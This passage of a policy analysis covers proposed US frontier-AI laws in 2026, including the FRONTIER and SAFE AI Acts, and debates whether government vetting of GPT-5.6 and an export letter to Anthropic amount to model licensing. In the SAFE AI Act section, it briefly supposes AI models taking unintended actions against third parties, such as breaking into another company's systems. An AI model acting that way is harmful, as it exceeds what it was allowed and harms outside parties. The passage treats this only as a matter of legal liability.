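The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defined a catastrophe much as California's SB 53 does, as roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. An order could apply to particular users, purposes or channels of access, so the Secretary would not have to take a whole model offline. It could also cover a model that a company used only internally.

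#### The SAFE AI Act's earlier tests

The SAFE AI Act would go further by requiring government evaluators to test models before the developer used them internally. The models would also have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties, such as breaking into another company's systems.

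Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the draft text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened on March 1, 2027, they would start on September 1, 2028. By comparison, Anthropic announced four versions of Mythos in the seven months from April to November 2026. Some private oversight may arrive sooner, since a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

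#### Prospects

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a separate Senate bill that would instead override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would let the government block certain unsafe models and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and still disagreed over who should run the tests.

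### Whether the government was already licensing models

In June 2026, the government vetted the first GPT-5.6 customers, and the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These actions led critics to argue that the United States already had a licensing system. The table compares both actions with the six parts of a licence.

| Part | GPT-5.6 partners | Letter to Anthropic |
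|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | None in law, though OpenAI submitted names | Yes, for access by foreign nationals |
| Stated criteria | None published | A rule on foreign military intelligence, but no standard for judging a model |
| Deadline | None | 90 days to decide an export application or refer it to the president |
| Reasons | None published | A stated risk, without the facts behind it |
| Right of appeal | None | An appeal within the Commerce Department; the Export Control Reform Act excludes the usual court review of agency decisions |
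| Penalty | None | Fines and prison |

For GPT-5.6, officials had the most important power of a licensing authority, because the first customers needed their approval. The request also led OpenAI to start with a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", as its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress. The arrangement was licensing in practice for the 13-day partner stage, but it had none of the four protections and no legal force, so OpenAI could lawfully have refused. The evidence that OpenAI also needed approval for its public launch on July 9 is weaker, because the White House denied it.

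Unlike the GPT-5.6 request, the letter to Anthropic was legally binding. It imposed a licence requirement, but on exports rather than release, and it arrived three days after the launch. The protections in export law were also of little use to Anthropic, because the 90-day limit and the appeal apply only after a company has applied for a licence. Anthropic had to stop foreign access immediately, and its application would probably have failed. Most seriously, Anthropic had no standard to check its model against before launch and no chance to answer the evidence before cutting off foreign access.

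The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. That is plausible if developers believe that refusing a request could lead to an export-control letter. No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI this way, and they have not asked for the same approval of every model since. Even occasional pressure may worry a developer about to launch, but "occasional licensing by pressure" describes the practice better than "a licensing regime".

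#### How the July bill would have changed the Anthropic case

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have needed to find an imminent catastrophic risk before restricting Fable 5 on safety grounds. Help with a cyber weapon would have counted only if it was "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic's tests would therefore have been a strong defence, because they showed that weaker, publicly available models found the same flaws.

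The bill would not necessarily have brought Fable 5 back sooner. Under the bill, a provisional order issued on June 12 could have lasted until July 27, but Commerce lifted its actual controls on June 30. Officials could also have avoided the bill's protections by using export controls. The bill made emergency orders the only federal means of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but the June letter cited foreign military intelligence, which officials could have argued was a different ground.

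### The arguments over licensing

#### Accountability

Supporters of a licence argue that companies should not be the only judges of their own models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compared AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves. A licence would also make clear who was responsible for a release. OpenAI and the White House gave different accounts of who was responsible for the release of GPT-5.6.

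Opponents reply that officials can abuse the power to approve releases. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election, but not its Democratic counterpart. Officials could do that under the present informal system too, and a law with published criteria and court review would make it easier to detect. The center wants Congress to let the executive restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Senators also asked the administration for a public framework set by statute in an August letter (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

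The case for accountability is therefore a better argument for putting the government's powers into law than for requiring approval of every model.

#### Delay

Frontier models go out of date much faster than drugs. A 180-day review like the FDA's, starting on Fable 5's launch date of June 9, would have run until December 6. By then Anthropic had released two successors, the first after 84 days and the second 69 days later. Even a 90-day review would have taken longer than either interval. Slow licensing would also delay defenders' access to better tools.

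Supporters can answer that the law could set a short deadline and that much of the testing could happen before a model is finished. Evaluators working inside a company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would already be familiar with the model a month before launch. Officials could also review only what had changed since the last approved version. It is harder to decide what should happen if officials miss the deadline. Automatic approval would protect developers from official delays, but it could let through the most complicated models, which take longest to test. Automatic refusal would let officials block a model without explaining why.

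#### Whether officials are competent to decide

A licensing system depends on the people who examine the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a proposed check before release would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the work that the July bill would give a new Commerce office: writing rules, licensing assessors, reviewing incident reports, collecting fees and advising on emergency orders. If the office fell behind, it would either approve models it had barely examined or delay safe ones.

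More funding could help, and an earlier House draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The workload would also be small, because the institute counted only about five frontier developers. It suggested that at this scale, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on outside organisations. These could hire specialists the government cannot afford, but a company that depends on a developer for work has a reason to please it. The July FRONTIER Act barred developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result and required yearly reports to Congress on assessors' independence. It also protected licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over disasters involving models they had assessed, which removed one reason to be careful.

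Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice said that audits and data sharing under the House draft could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill let developers require auditors to work on the developers' premises and forbid auditors to copy documents. These restrictions reduce the risk of a leak, but auditors may also find less.

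#### Advantage to large firms

A licence may protect established developers from competition, because a company with hundreds of lawyers can handle an application more easily than a start-up can. OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and this makes some critics more suspicious.

Legislators can respond by exempting smaller companies. The July FRONTIER Act would require outside safety assessments only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Its sponsors argued in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte) that tying the rules to research spending would spare smaller innovators needless red tape.

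The exemption works only while dangerous models are expensive to build. A test of abilities, like the classified benchmark under Trump's order, would also identify dangerous models that are cheap to build, but every small developer would then have to find out whether its model needed review. A free preliminary test, with full review only for models that failed it, would spare small companies most of the cost.

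#### Foreign and open-weight rivals

The White House has warned that heavy regulation could weaken the United States in its competition with China. An American licensing requirement could stop a Chinese company from selling a model in the United States but not from releasing it elsewhere. A 90-day review could erase almost all of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured over China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at least among models the public can buy.

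The developer would still have its model during the review and could keep building the next one, so the technical lead would shrink much less. The argument about China is therefore a strong objection to long reviews but a weak one to short reviews.

An emergency order comes too late for an American open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The July FRONTIER Act extended emergency orders to modified copies, but an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. Someone abroad with no ties to the developer could keep running the model. The security case for approval before release is therefore strongest for the most capable open-weight models, which the August framework leaves out.
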